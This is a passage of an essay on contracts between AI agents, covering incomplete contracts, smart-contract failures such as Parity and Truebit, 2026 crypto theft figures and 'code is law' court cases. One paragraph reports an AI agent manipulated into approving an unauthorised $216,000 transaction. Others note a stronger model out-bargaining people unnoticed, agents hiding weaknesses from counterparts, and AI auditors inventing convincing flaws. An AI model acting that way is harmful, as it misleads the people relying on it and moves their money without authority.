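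Sklaroff's best example involves Ripple and R3, two blockchain companies that might have been expected to favour code but used an ordinary contract. Their partnership agreement gave R3 an option to buy five billion of Ripple's tokens at $0.0085 each, and required the two to negotiate a longer-term deal in good faith. The price rose to about $0.20, making the option worth roughly a billion dollars, and Ripple accused R3 of breaking its promises. A smart contract could have transferred the tokens automatically, but it couldn't have checked whether R3 had negotiated in good faith. The case also shows a drawback of flexibility, since the two companies ended up suing each other over what the vague terms required.

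Electronic data interchange, an older technology in which one company's computer sends orders straight to another's, had a better record. Companies have used it since the 1970s, and Sklaroff cites research that found no reported lawsuit over a contract formed this way in about four decades. This may be partly because the software left little room for misunderstanding, but Sklaroff gives more weight to the relationships between the companies, which already trusted each other, had spent a lot on connecting their systems, and let managers sort out problems informally. AI agents that trade once with strangers have none of these advantages.

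The objection is weaker for smart contracts on private blockchains, where the operator can often undo a transaction. Sklaroff was writing mainly about public blockchains such as Ethereum. Even on those, the supplier could send the customer's money back and accept it again 60 days later. The parties could also include a general clause that releases the money whenever both sign, and then write new terms. Sklaroff replies that including a right to renegotiate only moves the cost to the drafting stage. That is convincing for detailed clauses about particular changes, but a general clause requires no foresight, and programmers can reuse it in every contract.

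A general clause has another drawback. When only the buyer can judge the work and both sides can change the price, the buyer can use threats to avoid paying the agreed price. The parties then have to choose between protection from this kind of hold-up and the ability to adapt, and better programming won't give them both.

### What cheap drafting changes

Much of the theory of incomplete contracts assumes that thinking ahead and writing down terms take a lot of effort. AI agents can do both with very little. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons economists have given for why contracts are incomplete, and easier drafting affects some of these reasons much more than others.

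| Reason for the gap | Likely effect of agents that draft cheaply |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody thought of the event. | Fewer gaps, but some remain |
| Covering the event cost too much effort. | Most of these gaps disappear |
| A dispute over the term would cost too much. | Helps if checking also gets cheaper |
| No outsider could verify the event. | Little change |
| The parties wanted to wait for more information. | Waiting becomes cheaper |
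| One side gained by keeping quiet. | Possibly more gaps |

Ciliberto and colleagues think AI is removing most of the work that writing precise, machine-checkable specifications used to take. They also expect people to reuse reviewed templates for common deals such as payments and bookings. This could eliminate many careless gaps, but they accept that enforcement can't repair an agreement whose terms are wrong.

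Even capable agents may leave out clauses for things going wrong. In the catering experiment described earlier, recent models included them only when the researchers prompted them to. A better prompt can fix that, but it can't produce a clause for an event that neither agent imagines. Even 20 yes-or-no events can combine in more than a million ways, and an agent that wrote rules for every combination could still miss a twenty-first event.

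Terms that depend on facts nobody can prove are a harder problem. An agent can write "the labels must suit the buyer's purpose" in a fraction of a second, but that speed doesn't make the clause any easier to enforce. Agents would help more by proposing tests, such as the random sample of 400 labels, that turn a vague requirement into something an outsider can check.

Extra tests can do harm, though. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom: when only some parts of a job can be measured, it can be better to leave a measurable target out of the contract. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving. Bonuses for speed and file format in a labelling contract could similarly make the seller careless about accuracy. Agents that add a clause for everything they can measure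 would run into this problem more often than people who don't bother to.

A party can also hide what it knows, even when drafting extra terms takes little effort. Suppose the seller's agent knows that its model confuses vans with cars. Proposing a term about vans would reveal the weakness and lower the price, so the agent doesn't mention them. A stronger agent might also think of more events in advance and mention only those that favour its principal. Anthropic's Project Deal gives some reason to worry, because the stronger model got better prices and the people it bargained against didn't seem to notice.

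Agents can negotiate with little time or expense, so they could avoid much of the waste from rigid terms by leaving gaps in their contracts and negotiating when something happens. But this wouldn't prevent the hold-up problem, which Grossman and Hart found even when they assumed renegotiation was free. In the labelling example, the seller refuses because it expects to spend $60 and then receive $50, and agreeing on the $50 faster doesn't change that. Easier negotiation could even make hold-up more common, because an agent can try to reopen the price on every order, while a person may feel that doing so isn't worth an awkward conversation.

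### Norms and courts that fill the gaps

People often make incomplete contracts without much trouble. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a worker who carries boxes across a room for a fixed payment per box. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Someone who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

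In their view, the worker's contract covers the vase through terms that courts and social norms supply. Both sides know this when they make the deal, so they don't have to think of everything. Such terms also limit what the employer can demand. For example, the worker doesn't have to finish the job if the employer locks the door.

They suggest that an AI system would need to work out what the people around it would accept, as the worker does, rather than follow a fixed list of norms. The boxes the robot is moving might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those patients.

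They wrote this before agents built on language models were common. Such an agent has learned a great deal from text about how people behave and would probably avoid the vase, but it doesn't always act on what it has learned. Whether the models in the catering experiment kept their deals depended heavily on their instructions, which the other side normally can't see.

Holden and Malani are less enthusiastic about letting courts fill gaps. In one of their examples, a seller promises a widget by Friday and agrees to pay $150 if it doesn't deliver. A hurricane then destroys the factory. A court might excuse the seller or make it pay, and the parties can't be sure which when they set the price. A program would collect the $150, and the parties could test it beforehand on many imagined situations.

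Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think people are more willing to sign an unfinished deal if an outsider can fill the gaps, because they can work out roughly what a neutral outsider would decide. But Holden and Malani think uncertainty about that decision can put people off. The effect probably depends on how predictable the outsider is. It is hard to predict which court would hear a dispute over a $100 order between strangers in different countries, let alone how it would treat a rule about scooters. The agents could reduce the uncertainty by naming a judge in advance and testing it on sample disputes, which is cheap if the judge is an AI model.

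As a related solution, Holden and Malani propose that programmers write standard default rules that any smart contract can adopt. Many parties could then share the cost of writing terms for events such as hurricanes and late deliveries. These rules would help with events that have happened before, but someone would still have to decide what the parties would have wanted when something new happens.

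### What evidence would settle the disagreement

There is little public evidence about how AI agents handle events their contracts did not foresee. In the experiments with enforceable contracts described earlier, the agents mostly played games with fixed rules, so the results don't show what happens when an agreement stops making sense.

A researcher could test this by having pairs of agents negotiate orders that require the seller to spend money before delivery. Some pairs would have fixed terms, some could amend the deal by mutual consent, and in others the buyer could change the order at cost. The program could verify the work in some orders, while in the rest only the two agents could judge it. Halfway through, the researcher would introduce events that the instructions had not mentioned.

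If the arithmetic above is a good guide, amendment by consent should do better than locked prices when the program can verify the work. When it can't, locked prices should do better unless the buyer's needs change often. The case for locking would be weaker if sellers prepared just as willingly when prices could change, and the case for amendment would be weaker if buyers' agents regularly invented changes to get a discount.

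Marketplaces may already have records that could show how often orders change after work begins and, for sellers willing to share their costs, how closely new prices follow those costs. If a typical change adds $10 to the cost and $12 to the price, there is little hold-up to prevent, and locking the terms would mostly stop useful changes. If the price rises by $55 instead, buyers need better protection at the start. Researchers would also need to look at the offers sellers turned down, because the records would not include jobs that sellers refused for fear of hold-up.

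## Code that did something its authors did not intend

A smart contract can go wrong even when the agents' agreement covers everything, because the code may not match the agreement. Suppose they agree on a cent per image, but whoever writes the program misplaces the decimal point and sets the price at a dollar. A seller who delivered 100 images could then collect $100 instead of $1, because the program would pay the price in its code. A judge who read the agents' messages would see the mistake and could hold them to the price they meant.

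Errors in smart contracts have cost users a lot of money, and the companies involved often publish a post-mortem. The cases below come from ordinary blockchain projects, not from deals between AI agents, but an escrow program for agents would use the same kind of code.

### The Parity wallets

Parity Technologies, a company that wrote software for Ethereum, gave away smart contracts that served as wallets and released money only when several people had signed. Startups that had raised money by selling tokens used these wallets so that no single person could empty the account. In July 2017 thieves used a bug in the wallets to steal over $30 million, and Parity published a corrected version the next day.

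Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* (2017) explains the new design. Each wallet was now a small program that relied on one shared program, the library, for most of its functions, including sending money. Parity never finished setting up the library, so it had no owner. On November 6 a user called devops199 became its owner and deleted it.

According to Parity's post-mortem, quoted in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017), this blocked 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether. The ether was worth about $170 million at that week's price, and nobody gained it. The user called it an accident, but the founder of a startup with about $1 million in one of the wallets thought it was deliberate.

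The Ethereum Foundation's developers and others had audited Parity's original wallet code. When Parity split the code in two, it changed as little as possible to stay close to the audited version. As a result, the library kept a function that let its owner shut it down permanently, which made sense only for a wallet. In August a contributor had warned Parity about the flaw and recommended a change, but Parity considered the change a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a routine update.

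The owners of the wallets couldn't connect them to a new library. Proskauer concluded that the only complete remedy was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum itself that the network would have to agree on, as it had after the 2016 theft from The DAO. CoinDesk's *Parity Team Publishes Postmortem on $160 Million Ether Freeze* reported that Parity offered "no timeline" for releasing the money. The network never made the change, and the ether is still frozen.

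Suing Parity looked unpromising too. The licence provided the software "as is", and American courts usually uphold such terms. A user could have claimed negligence, but would have had to persuade a court that the maker of free software owed its users a duty of care. Even if the user had won, Parity might not have had enough money or insurance to pay.

Contracts between agents could fail the same way if they share code. Standard templates save money, but if 5,000 labelling orders of $100 each depend on one library, deleting it freezes $500,000 at once. Giving each order its own complete copy of the program would be safer, because breaking one copy would freeze only $100. The copies would still share any bug in the template, so an attacker could break them one by one.

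### Truebit

Truebit, a service for checking computations, launched on Ethereum in April 2021. One of its smart contracts sold a token called TRU for ether and bought it back at prices set by a formula. On January 8, 2026, an attacker obtained a huge amount of TRU for nothing and sold it back to the contract for 8,535 ether. Rekt's *Truebit* (2026) puts the loss at $26.2 million, and other estimates are slightly higher. The attack cost less than $40, according to *The Truebit Exploit Explained* (2026), a post-mortem by the security company Cantina.

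Truebit's price formula priced some orders at zero because of an arithmetic error. A program stores each number in a fixed amount of space, and a number that gets too big can roll over to a small one, like the odometer of an old car. Truebit's programmers had guarded most of the formula against this but missed one step.

Truebit didn't mean to give its tokens away. A price of zero contradicts the formula that its own program was supposed to calculate, whereas B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price in *Quoine* himself. A court would probably find a mistake without much difficulty, but the buyer would be hard to find. Rekt reports that the buyer sent the ether to Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where money came from.

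Truebit couldn't reverse the theft. The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026) reported that it contacted law enforcement and urged people not to use the affected contract. Holders of Truebit's token, TRU, also lost money because its price fell by 99.9%, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). CPO Magazine later found that commenters in Truebit's community broadly considered the project permanently compromised.

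Truebit's contract held money for almost five years before the theft, although the flaw had apparently been there since the launch. Cantina cites this as evidence against assuming that a contract is safe because it has gone years without a theft while anyone could attack it. Truebit had not published the source code of the contract that set the prices, and Cantina found no public audit. Rekt adds that the pseudonymous developer Banteg had publicly criticised the pricing design in 2021. Truebit's contracts were upgradeable, so it could have replaced the code at any time before the theft.

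### The BN254 warning

Tornado Cash, where the Truebit money went, now has a serious problem. Users deposit ether and later withdraw it to a new address. To withdraw, they submit a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. These proofs depend on an elliptic curve called BN254, which was chosen because certain calculations on it were supposed to be too hard for any attacker.

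On December 6, 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso published an advisory, *A security warning about the BN254 curve*. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) quotes its main conclusion, that the curve "should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers". Abrams (2026) writes in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that an attack would need only today's computers.

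The researchers did not disclose the weakness or the cost of an attack. But White reports that Drake separately saw a "material chance" that someone could drain Tornado Cash with a single forged proof, for far less than it holds. White puts Tornado Cash's holdings at about $491 million. CoinLab cites a lower count from The Block, about $444 million in its four pools. Neither White nor CoinLab reports an actual attack.

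Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts to repair them, so the Foundation could only tell users to withdraw over the coming weeks and not to panic or rush. Users withdrew about $7.4 million in the first three hours, less than 2% of the total. Anyone who misses the news or has lost the secret note needed to withdraw will remain exposed.

If someone does forge a proof, Tornado Cash's code will do what its authors wrote and pay anyone whose proof passes the check, but an assumption the code relies on will have failed. Two other privacy tools, Railgun and Privacy Pools, rely on the same assumption, as do some systems that move transactions and assets between blockchains. Some of these can switch to a different proof system if their users vote for it. The Foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not affected.

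The labelling order could have the same weakness. If the seller's proof about the encrypted images relied on BN254, a seller able to forge that proof could collect $100 for an empty file. Unlike Tornado Cash's users, the buyer couldn't withdraw early. Even with a clause that releases the money when both sign, a dishonest seller might refuse to sign.

Other proof systems have also turned out weaker than people thought. Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the estimates for some newer systems keep changing as researchers disprove the conjectures behind them. This is a bigger problem for a contract meant to hold money for years than for a one-week order, which can use whichever system looks strongest that week.

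### How thieves took the money in 2026

Security firms count these losses in different ways. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) compares three totals for the first half of the year:

| Firm | What it counted | Incidents | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blockaid | Exploits it had verified | 212 | About $1.1 billion |
| Immunefi | Hacks of cryptocurrency projects | 207 | About $972 million |
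| QuillAudits | Hacks of decentralised finance only | 87 | $935.3 million |

The totals largely overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, means lending, trading and similar services that run on smart contracts. Blockaid and Immunefi both counted more incidents than in any earlier half-year. Total losses were lower than a year before, when thieves took $1.5 billion from a single exchange, Bybit. All three firms sell security services, so they have some interest in making the danger look large.

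Most of the money didn't go through flaws in contract code. Unchained (2026) reports that Blockaid attributed about $789 million, or 74%, to what it calls operational security attacks. Here the attackers got hold of passwords or private keys, or broke into the systems that sign transactions, carry messages between blockchains or run a project's servers. That leaves less than $300 million for contract flaws and everything else. (Immunefi also has a 74% figure, but it is the fall in DeFi losses from their 2022 peak.)

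Blockaid linked two thefts in April, totalling $577 million, to North Korea. One was from Drift, which Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) describes as the leading decentralised exchange of its kind on the Solana blockchain. Drift's post-mortem describes a six-month intelligence operation in which the attackers met its contributors in person. In the other theft, from KelpDAO, the attackers forged a message between two blockchains that only one verifier had to approve.

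The code mostly worked, and the people and servers around it failed, which gives defenders of smart contracts some support. But users of these services had put their money in programs partly to avoid trusting people. A seller's agent can read every line of an escrow program and still not know whether the operator keeps its keys safe, or whether one employee could hand them to a thief. Ostium's false price reports also came through computers outside the blockchain.

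But the share of money lost depends heavily on a few enormous thefts. In Blockaid's count, attacks on contract code were more common than operational attacks but took less in total. A government's hackers won't spend six months befriending the operator of a program that holds $100, but they might if it held deposits for a million agents. These totals also leave out the contracts that worked. To estimate the risk of an ordinary order, a researcher would need to know how much money passed safely through similar programs.

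If an AI agent can sign transactions for its principal, an attacker who can persuade the agent doesn't need to steal the key or find a flaw in the contract. Blockaid's count includes the first reported case of someone manipulating an AI agent into approving an unauthorised transaction, which cost a company called Bankr $216,000. Blockaid expects several more such incidents in the second half of the year.

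### AI that looks for flaws

AI has made flaws easier to find for both attackers and auditors. Keeping source code unpublished, as Truebit did, may once have slowed attackers. Cantina says that scanning whole blockchains and analysing unpublished programs are now far more accessible. Blockaid verified about 3.4 times as many incidents in six months as in all of 2025. AI may explain part of that rise, but the firm may also have become better at detecting attacks.

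As a rough example, suppose a program has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let a thief take all the money in it. Searching for the flaw is then worth $1 to a thief if the program holds $100, and $5,000 if it holds $500,000. If the search requires an expert who charges $10,000, neither program is worth searching. If an AI model can do it for $50, only the larger program is. Small orders are therefore somewhat protected by their size, but not when one program holds the money for thousands of them.

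Defenders also save money by using AI to look for flaws. The Ethereum Foundation used several AI agents to find a serious flaw, since fixed, that could have let someone remotely shut down computers that validate Ethereum's transactions. According to bitbank's *Ethereum Foundation、AIでバリデーターノード停止につながる脆弱性を発見・修正*, a Japanese summary of a CoinDesk report, the agents also described flaws that did not exist, with convincing explanations and attack code, so people had to do the final checking.

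Attackers still have an advantage because they need only one serious flaw that the defenders missed. They may also earn much more by exploiting a flaw than a researcher would by reporting it. Immunefi, a platform on which projects pay researchers for reporting bugs, paid about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). That is roughly $16,000 per bug, while whoever exploited the flaw in Truebit gained $26.2 million. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most bugs are much less serious than Truebit's. But a project that holds $26 million and offers $16,000 for a report of its worst flaw is relying on the finder to be honest.

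Immunefi attributes much of the fall in DeFi losses since 2022 to bug bounties, audit competitions and continuous monitoring. This is plausible, but Immunefi sells such services, and other things changed over the same period.

### Audits and proofs

An audit covers only the version that the auditors read. Parity's restructured wallets show that even a cautious change to the code can leave an earlier audit of little use. The obvious answer is to audit every new version, and AI should make that cheaper.

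A formal proof shows that a program meets a written requirement for every possible input. For Truebit, "nobody can get tokens for nothing" would have been an easy requirement to write, and any serious attempt to prove it would have run into the faulty step. Cantina recommends such methods along with repeated audits.

Proofs would have helped less with Parity. Someone could have correctly proved that only the library's owner could delete it. A useful proof would have had to show something else, such as that no stranger could become the owner, or that nobody could delete the library at all. A proof about Tornado Cash's code would normally have assumed that the curve was secure.

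Still, a page of requirements is much easier to check than a long program. Before the buyer's agent pays into an escrow program, it could write its own list of requirements, for example that the program never pays more than a cent per image and always returns unearned money after Friday. The seller's agent could do the same. The program with the misplaced decimal point would have failed the buyer's first requirement before any money moved. The lists wouldn't help if both agents misunderstood the deal in the same way, which is more likely if they run on the same model.

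### Code that someone can change

The other defence is to make the code replaceable. Developers of ordinary software fix mistakes by releasing a new version, but smart contract developers often can't. *Smart contracts vulnerabilities*, an academic study of the Parity freeze, gives this as one reason blockchain programming needs its own engineering standards.

Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017) described a solution a few months before the freeze, which was to let owners change the library a wallet uses while keeping its address and money. With this feature, the owners of the 587 wallets could have switched to a new library and kept using their wallets.

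But users must then trust whoever can replace the code, because that party could install a program that sends itself the money. If the operator of the labelling escrow holds this power, the two agents are again relying on a company, much as they would on a marketplace. They may not notice, since the program they read before paying could look fair.

Some projects, such as Tornado Cash, let their token holders vote on upgrades instead. In May 2023 an attacker took over Tornado Cash's governance system. According to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023), the holders approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as an earlier one, but it contained an extra function that the attacker used to create 1.2 million votes for themselves. The attacker took more than $1 million from the governance system, but Fortune (2023) reported no immediate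 damage to the protocol.

Tornado Cash's users had their deposits in contracts that nobody could change, so the attacker who won control of the votes in 2023 could not rewrite them. This protected users then, but three years later the same feature may harm them, because it also keeps anyone from repairing the contracts.

Projects can make upgrades less dangerous by requiring several independent people to sign each one, although Blockaid says that thieves who approached signers through LinkedIn caused two of the half-year's four largest losses. They can also publish each upgrade a few days before it takes effect, so that users have time to inspect it. An AI agent comparing the two versions in 2023 could probably have spotted the extra function. But a delay leaves known flaws unfixed for those few days, and users with money in escrow may be unable to withdraw it.

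For a $100 order that lasts a week, the agents can mostly avoid choosing between fixed code and code that someone can repair. Each order can run on fixed code, and the programmers can put corrections into the template for new orders. A flaw then threatens only the orders that are open when someone finds it. A contract that will hold millions of dollars for ten years has time for its code and cryptography to become outdated, so it makes sense to let someone repair it, preferably someone the parties can identify and sue.

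Blockaid's totals don't show whether fixed code loses less per dollar held than code that can be changed. Users lost far more through keys and signers than through contract flaws, but many of the services that hold the most money may also be the ones that keep some power to change their code.

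## Who has the last word when code and law disagree

People who take money through a flaw in a smart contract sometimes deny that they stole it. They say they used the program exactly as written, and that everyone who put money in had accepted its rules. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes this theory, "code is law", as the view that any activity on blockchain software is permissible if it follows the logic of the code. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who popularised the phrase in 1999, meant instead that software restricts what people can do much as laws do, so the public should care who writes it.

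The labelling order with the misplaced decimal point, in which the seller collects $100 instead of $1 for 100 images, is a simple test. When the buyer asks for $99 back, the seller could argue as follows:

1. Both companies accepted the program's code as the terms of their deal.
2. The code allowed a payment of a dollar per image.
3. The buyer therefore agreed to that payment, and nobody may reverse it.

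The argument has some force because both sides could read the code before any money moved, and an AI agent can do that in seconds. If a judge can reopen a payment whenever the result looks wrong, the seller loses the certainty that made code attractive.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on Ethereum. *Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021) reports that it raised more than $160 million from over 10,000 people, who were to vote on which projects to fund, and that it ended up with roughly 15% of all ether. Its published terms came about as close to the first premise as any project has, stating that the code on the blockchain governed and that no other document could add to it.

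Soon after the fundraising closed, one of The DAO's creators announced a flaw common to Ethereum's smart contracts, along with a fix, and assured investors that no DAO money was at risk. Less than a week later, on June 17, 2016, someone used the flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

The next day an open letter appeared, supposedly from the attacker. The writer said they had found a "feature" in the code and "rightfully claimed" the ether, and threatened to sue anyone who tried to take it back. The threat seems inconsistent with the theory that code settles everything, since it relies on a court.

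The DAO's code delayed the attacker's final withdrawal by several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond. They wrote a new version of the network's software to move The DAO's ether into a contract that could only refund investors. In an informal online vote weighted by holdings, about 87% favoured the change, but the votes represented only about 5% of all ether. On July 20 most of the network switched to the new software.

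Ethereum's new software changed the balances that resulted from the theft but left the record of it in place, so the common claim that Ethereum rewrote its history is not strictly accurate. A minority thought the change betrayed the purpose of a blockchain and kept running the old software. Their network, Ethereum Classic, still exists, and the attacker kept the stolen coins there.

No court ruled on whether the investors had agreed to the attack, because most of them got their money back without suing. The seller of the images would probably argue that people who sign a contract without reading it are still bound by it, which is generally true, but they are bound by what a reasonable reader would take it to mean. Courts can also correct an obvious mistake in a written contract. The DAO's creators and any of its more than 10,000 investors who read the code all took it to be the rules of a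 fund.

The first premise is stronger for AI agents than it was for those investors. If the buyer's agent read the program, noticed the dollar and paid in anyway, a court would have little reason to help the buyer. But if both agents missed it, their messages about a cent are good evidence that neither company accepted a dollar.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a lending and trading service on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of Mango's token, then borrowed about $110 million of other users' money against his inflated position. He called this a legal trading strategy. Within days, Mango's token holders voted for a settlement in which he returned about $67 million and kept the rest, and they promised not to pursue criminal charges.

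Token holders can't bind prosecutors, however, and the FBI arrested Eisenberg that December. In April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud, in what the Justice Department called its first case of open-market manipulation involving cryptocurrency.

On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, for two different reasons. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in New York, which had too little connection to trades that Eisenberg made from Puerto Rico. That reason had nothing to do with code. The government could prosecute him again on those counts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

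The wire fraud acquittal depended on how Mango worked. Wire fraud requires a false statement, and the judge found none. Mango had no terms of service, only a button marked "borrow", and the trial evidence didn't show that pressing it created a duty to repay. Eisenberg hadn't lied about his collateral either, because the program measured the market value itself.

Prosecutors appealed. In a brief filed on December 22, 2025, they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They compared the program to software that banks use to approve loans. According to DL News, they also pointed out that people could change or pause Mango, and did so in response to Eisenberg. No ruling on the appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

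*Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, raises a further problem with the second premise. Mango's code could help define what its users expected of one another on Mango, but it couldn't make their conduct on other exchanges permissible. Prosecutors also accused Eisenberg of manipulating the token's price on those exchanges, and the judge assessed that conduct by its effect on the wider market.

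Another fraud case ended in a similar way in November 2026. Prosecutors had accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of stealing about $25 million in 2023 from traders who used automated programs on Ethereum. The first trial ended without a verdict after three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). A year later the judge acquitted both men. *Judge Acquits MIT Brothers in $25M MEV Wire Fraud Case* (2026), from Basis Desk, a crypto news site that uses AI to write its articles, reports that the judge found no material misrepresentation, because exploiting code on a public blockchain isn't automatically a lie.

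These rulings are victories for people who exploit code, but they don't establish the third step of the argument. A defendant who told no lie may still have no right to the money. In a civil case, the victim could rely on the law of mistake or unjust enrichment, and would have to meet a lower standard of proof. Mango's developers sued Eisenberg in 2023 for the money he had kept. The judges in *Quoine v B2C2* upheld the trades because of the exchange's written terms and the law of mistake, not because software had carried them out.

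The fraud rulings may also give less help to people who exploit AI agents than to people who exploit simpler programs. Eisenberg only pressed a button, whereas agents negotiate in sentences, which can contain false statements. If a seller's agent writes that the images show street traffic and they are blank, the buyer can point to that statement as false. A court would still have to decide whether the seller intended the falsehood.

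In another pending dispute, a man accused of taking $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance told a judge in July 2026 that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with the code (Law360, *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*). When the trial opened in September, his lawyers also argued that prosecutors couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard" (Law360, *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*). That defence could be even stronger for someone who acts through an agent and then deletes it.

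### Wormhole and Oasis

In February 2022 a thief took 120,000 ether, worth about $320 million, from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Jump, the trading company that backed Wormhole, replaced the ether the next day, so Wormhole's users lost nothing. Almost a year later the thief put much of the stolen money into vaults managed through Oasis, a service that automated loans on Ethereum.

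Oasis could change the smart contract behind this service, and on February 21, 2023, it used that power to take the assets in the thief's vaults. The High Court of England and Wales had ordered it to do everything necessary to retrieve them. The assets were worth about $225 million, and the thief had borrowed about $78 million against them. Oasis passed the assets to a court-authorised third party, which press reports identified as Jump.

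Oasis said the recovery was possible only because of a previously unknown weakness in the design of its administrative controls. This is awkward for "code is law", because if anything the code allows is fair, the thief had no complaint when Oasis used an unintended feature to take the assets back. A supporter of the theory can object that an administrator has promised to use its powers only for certain purposes, but then promises outside the code matter, and the victims of the original theft can rely on them too.

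The court needed a company that it could give orders to and that had the power to move the assets. Oasis met both conditions, so the court didn't need to know who the thief was. A court that wants to undo a payment from an escrow program will look for the same kind of company.

### Freezes by blockchain operators

Sometimes the people who run a blockchain override a smart contract. On many networks these people are validators, who check transactions and add them to the ledger. If enough of them refuse to process a payment, it doesn't happen, even if the contract calls for it.

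In October 2022, thieves took $566 million from a service on BNB Chain, the blockchain associated with the exchange Binance. According to Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance*, 19 of the chain's 26 validators stopped it, which cut the loss to about $100 million but also stopped everyone else's transactions.

Sui's validators intervened more selectively in May 2025, after an arithmetic error let a thief take about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. The thief had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but within hours the validators froze the other $162 million by ignoring all transactions from the thief's addresses. A week later, validators and the token holders who had backed them voted for a software change that would move the frozen money without the thief's signature. About 91% of the voting stake was in favour. Cetus restored most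 of its users' losses with the recovered assets, its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation, and promised them its own tokens for the rest.

In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from KelpDAO. Some of the stolen ether was on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Late on April 20, two or three days after the theft, Arbitrum's Security Council moved 30,766 ether to an address the thieves couldn't use. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued it at $71.1 million, about a quarter of the total. Nine of the council's twelve members must approve an action. The council acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026).

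The council couldn't freeze the rest of the stolen funds. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reported that soon after the freeze, wallets linked to the theft began sending about $175 million through services that hide where money comes from. Aave, a lending service that had accepted Kelp's token as collateral, faced $123 million to $230 million in bad debt, according to Whale Alert's *KelpDAO $293M rsETH Exploit* (2026).

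The ether can move again only after a further decision by Arbitrum's governance, according to Arbitrum's notice of the freeze, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Most members who replied supported the freeze, but several worried about the precedent. One asked when the council may freeze funds, whether the authorities must request it, and how soon a vote must follow. Another complained that there were no published criteria and wrote that "governance shouldn't rely on luck". A third compared the freeze with events at Aave, where decisions went through slower votes and the service couldn't adjust its settings before the damage spread.

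The council used its power again six months later. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. The next day, Arbitrum's council froze 8,425 ether and almost 75 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Together they were worth about $31 million at the prices Basis Desk gives.

This time Binance also went to court. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reported that the company said it had obtained a worldwide freezing order from the courts of Abu Dhabi. A judge there has since approved a six-week deadline for those holding the stolen assets to hand them over. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) lists the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected and puts the total recovered or frozen at about $2.86 billion. Operators stopped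 some of the money from moving, and the recovered assets are being kept separate while the court decides who owns them.

| Case | Who intervened, and how | How fast | Who could object | Who bore the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The DAO, 2016 | Most of Ethereum's network, by adopting new software | About five weeks | Anyone could stay on the old chain | Almost nobody on the new chain |
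| Mango Markets, 2022 | Token holders, by settling; then prosecutors | Days for the settlement; 18 months for convictions a judge later undid | Token holders by vote; Eisenberg in court | Mango's treasury, for what Eisenberg kept |
| Wormhole, 2022–23 | Oasis, by changing its contract on a court's order | Almost 13 months | The thief, by coming to court | Jump, less any assets it got back |
| Cetus, 2025 | Sui's validators, by blocking the thief and then changing the software | Hours to freeze; a week to approve the return | Validators and their backers, by vote | Mostly Cetus; some users waited for tokens |
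| KelpDAO, 2026 | Nine or more of Arbitrum's twelve council members | Two to three days | Nobody beforehand; token holders over the release | Kelp's users and Aave, for what nobody recovered |

Acting quickly leaves people less chance to object. The DAO's critics had weeks to argue and could leave with their own copy of the ledger, but only because a delay in the code held the money in place. The KelpDAO thieves would have moved everything in that time. A sensible compromise is to let a small group freeze assets quickly but require a slower, more open process before anyone receives them. Sui and Arbitrum both split the decision roughly this way.

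### Living with or without an override

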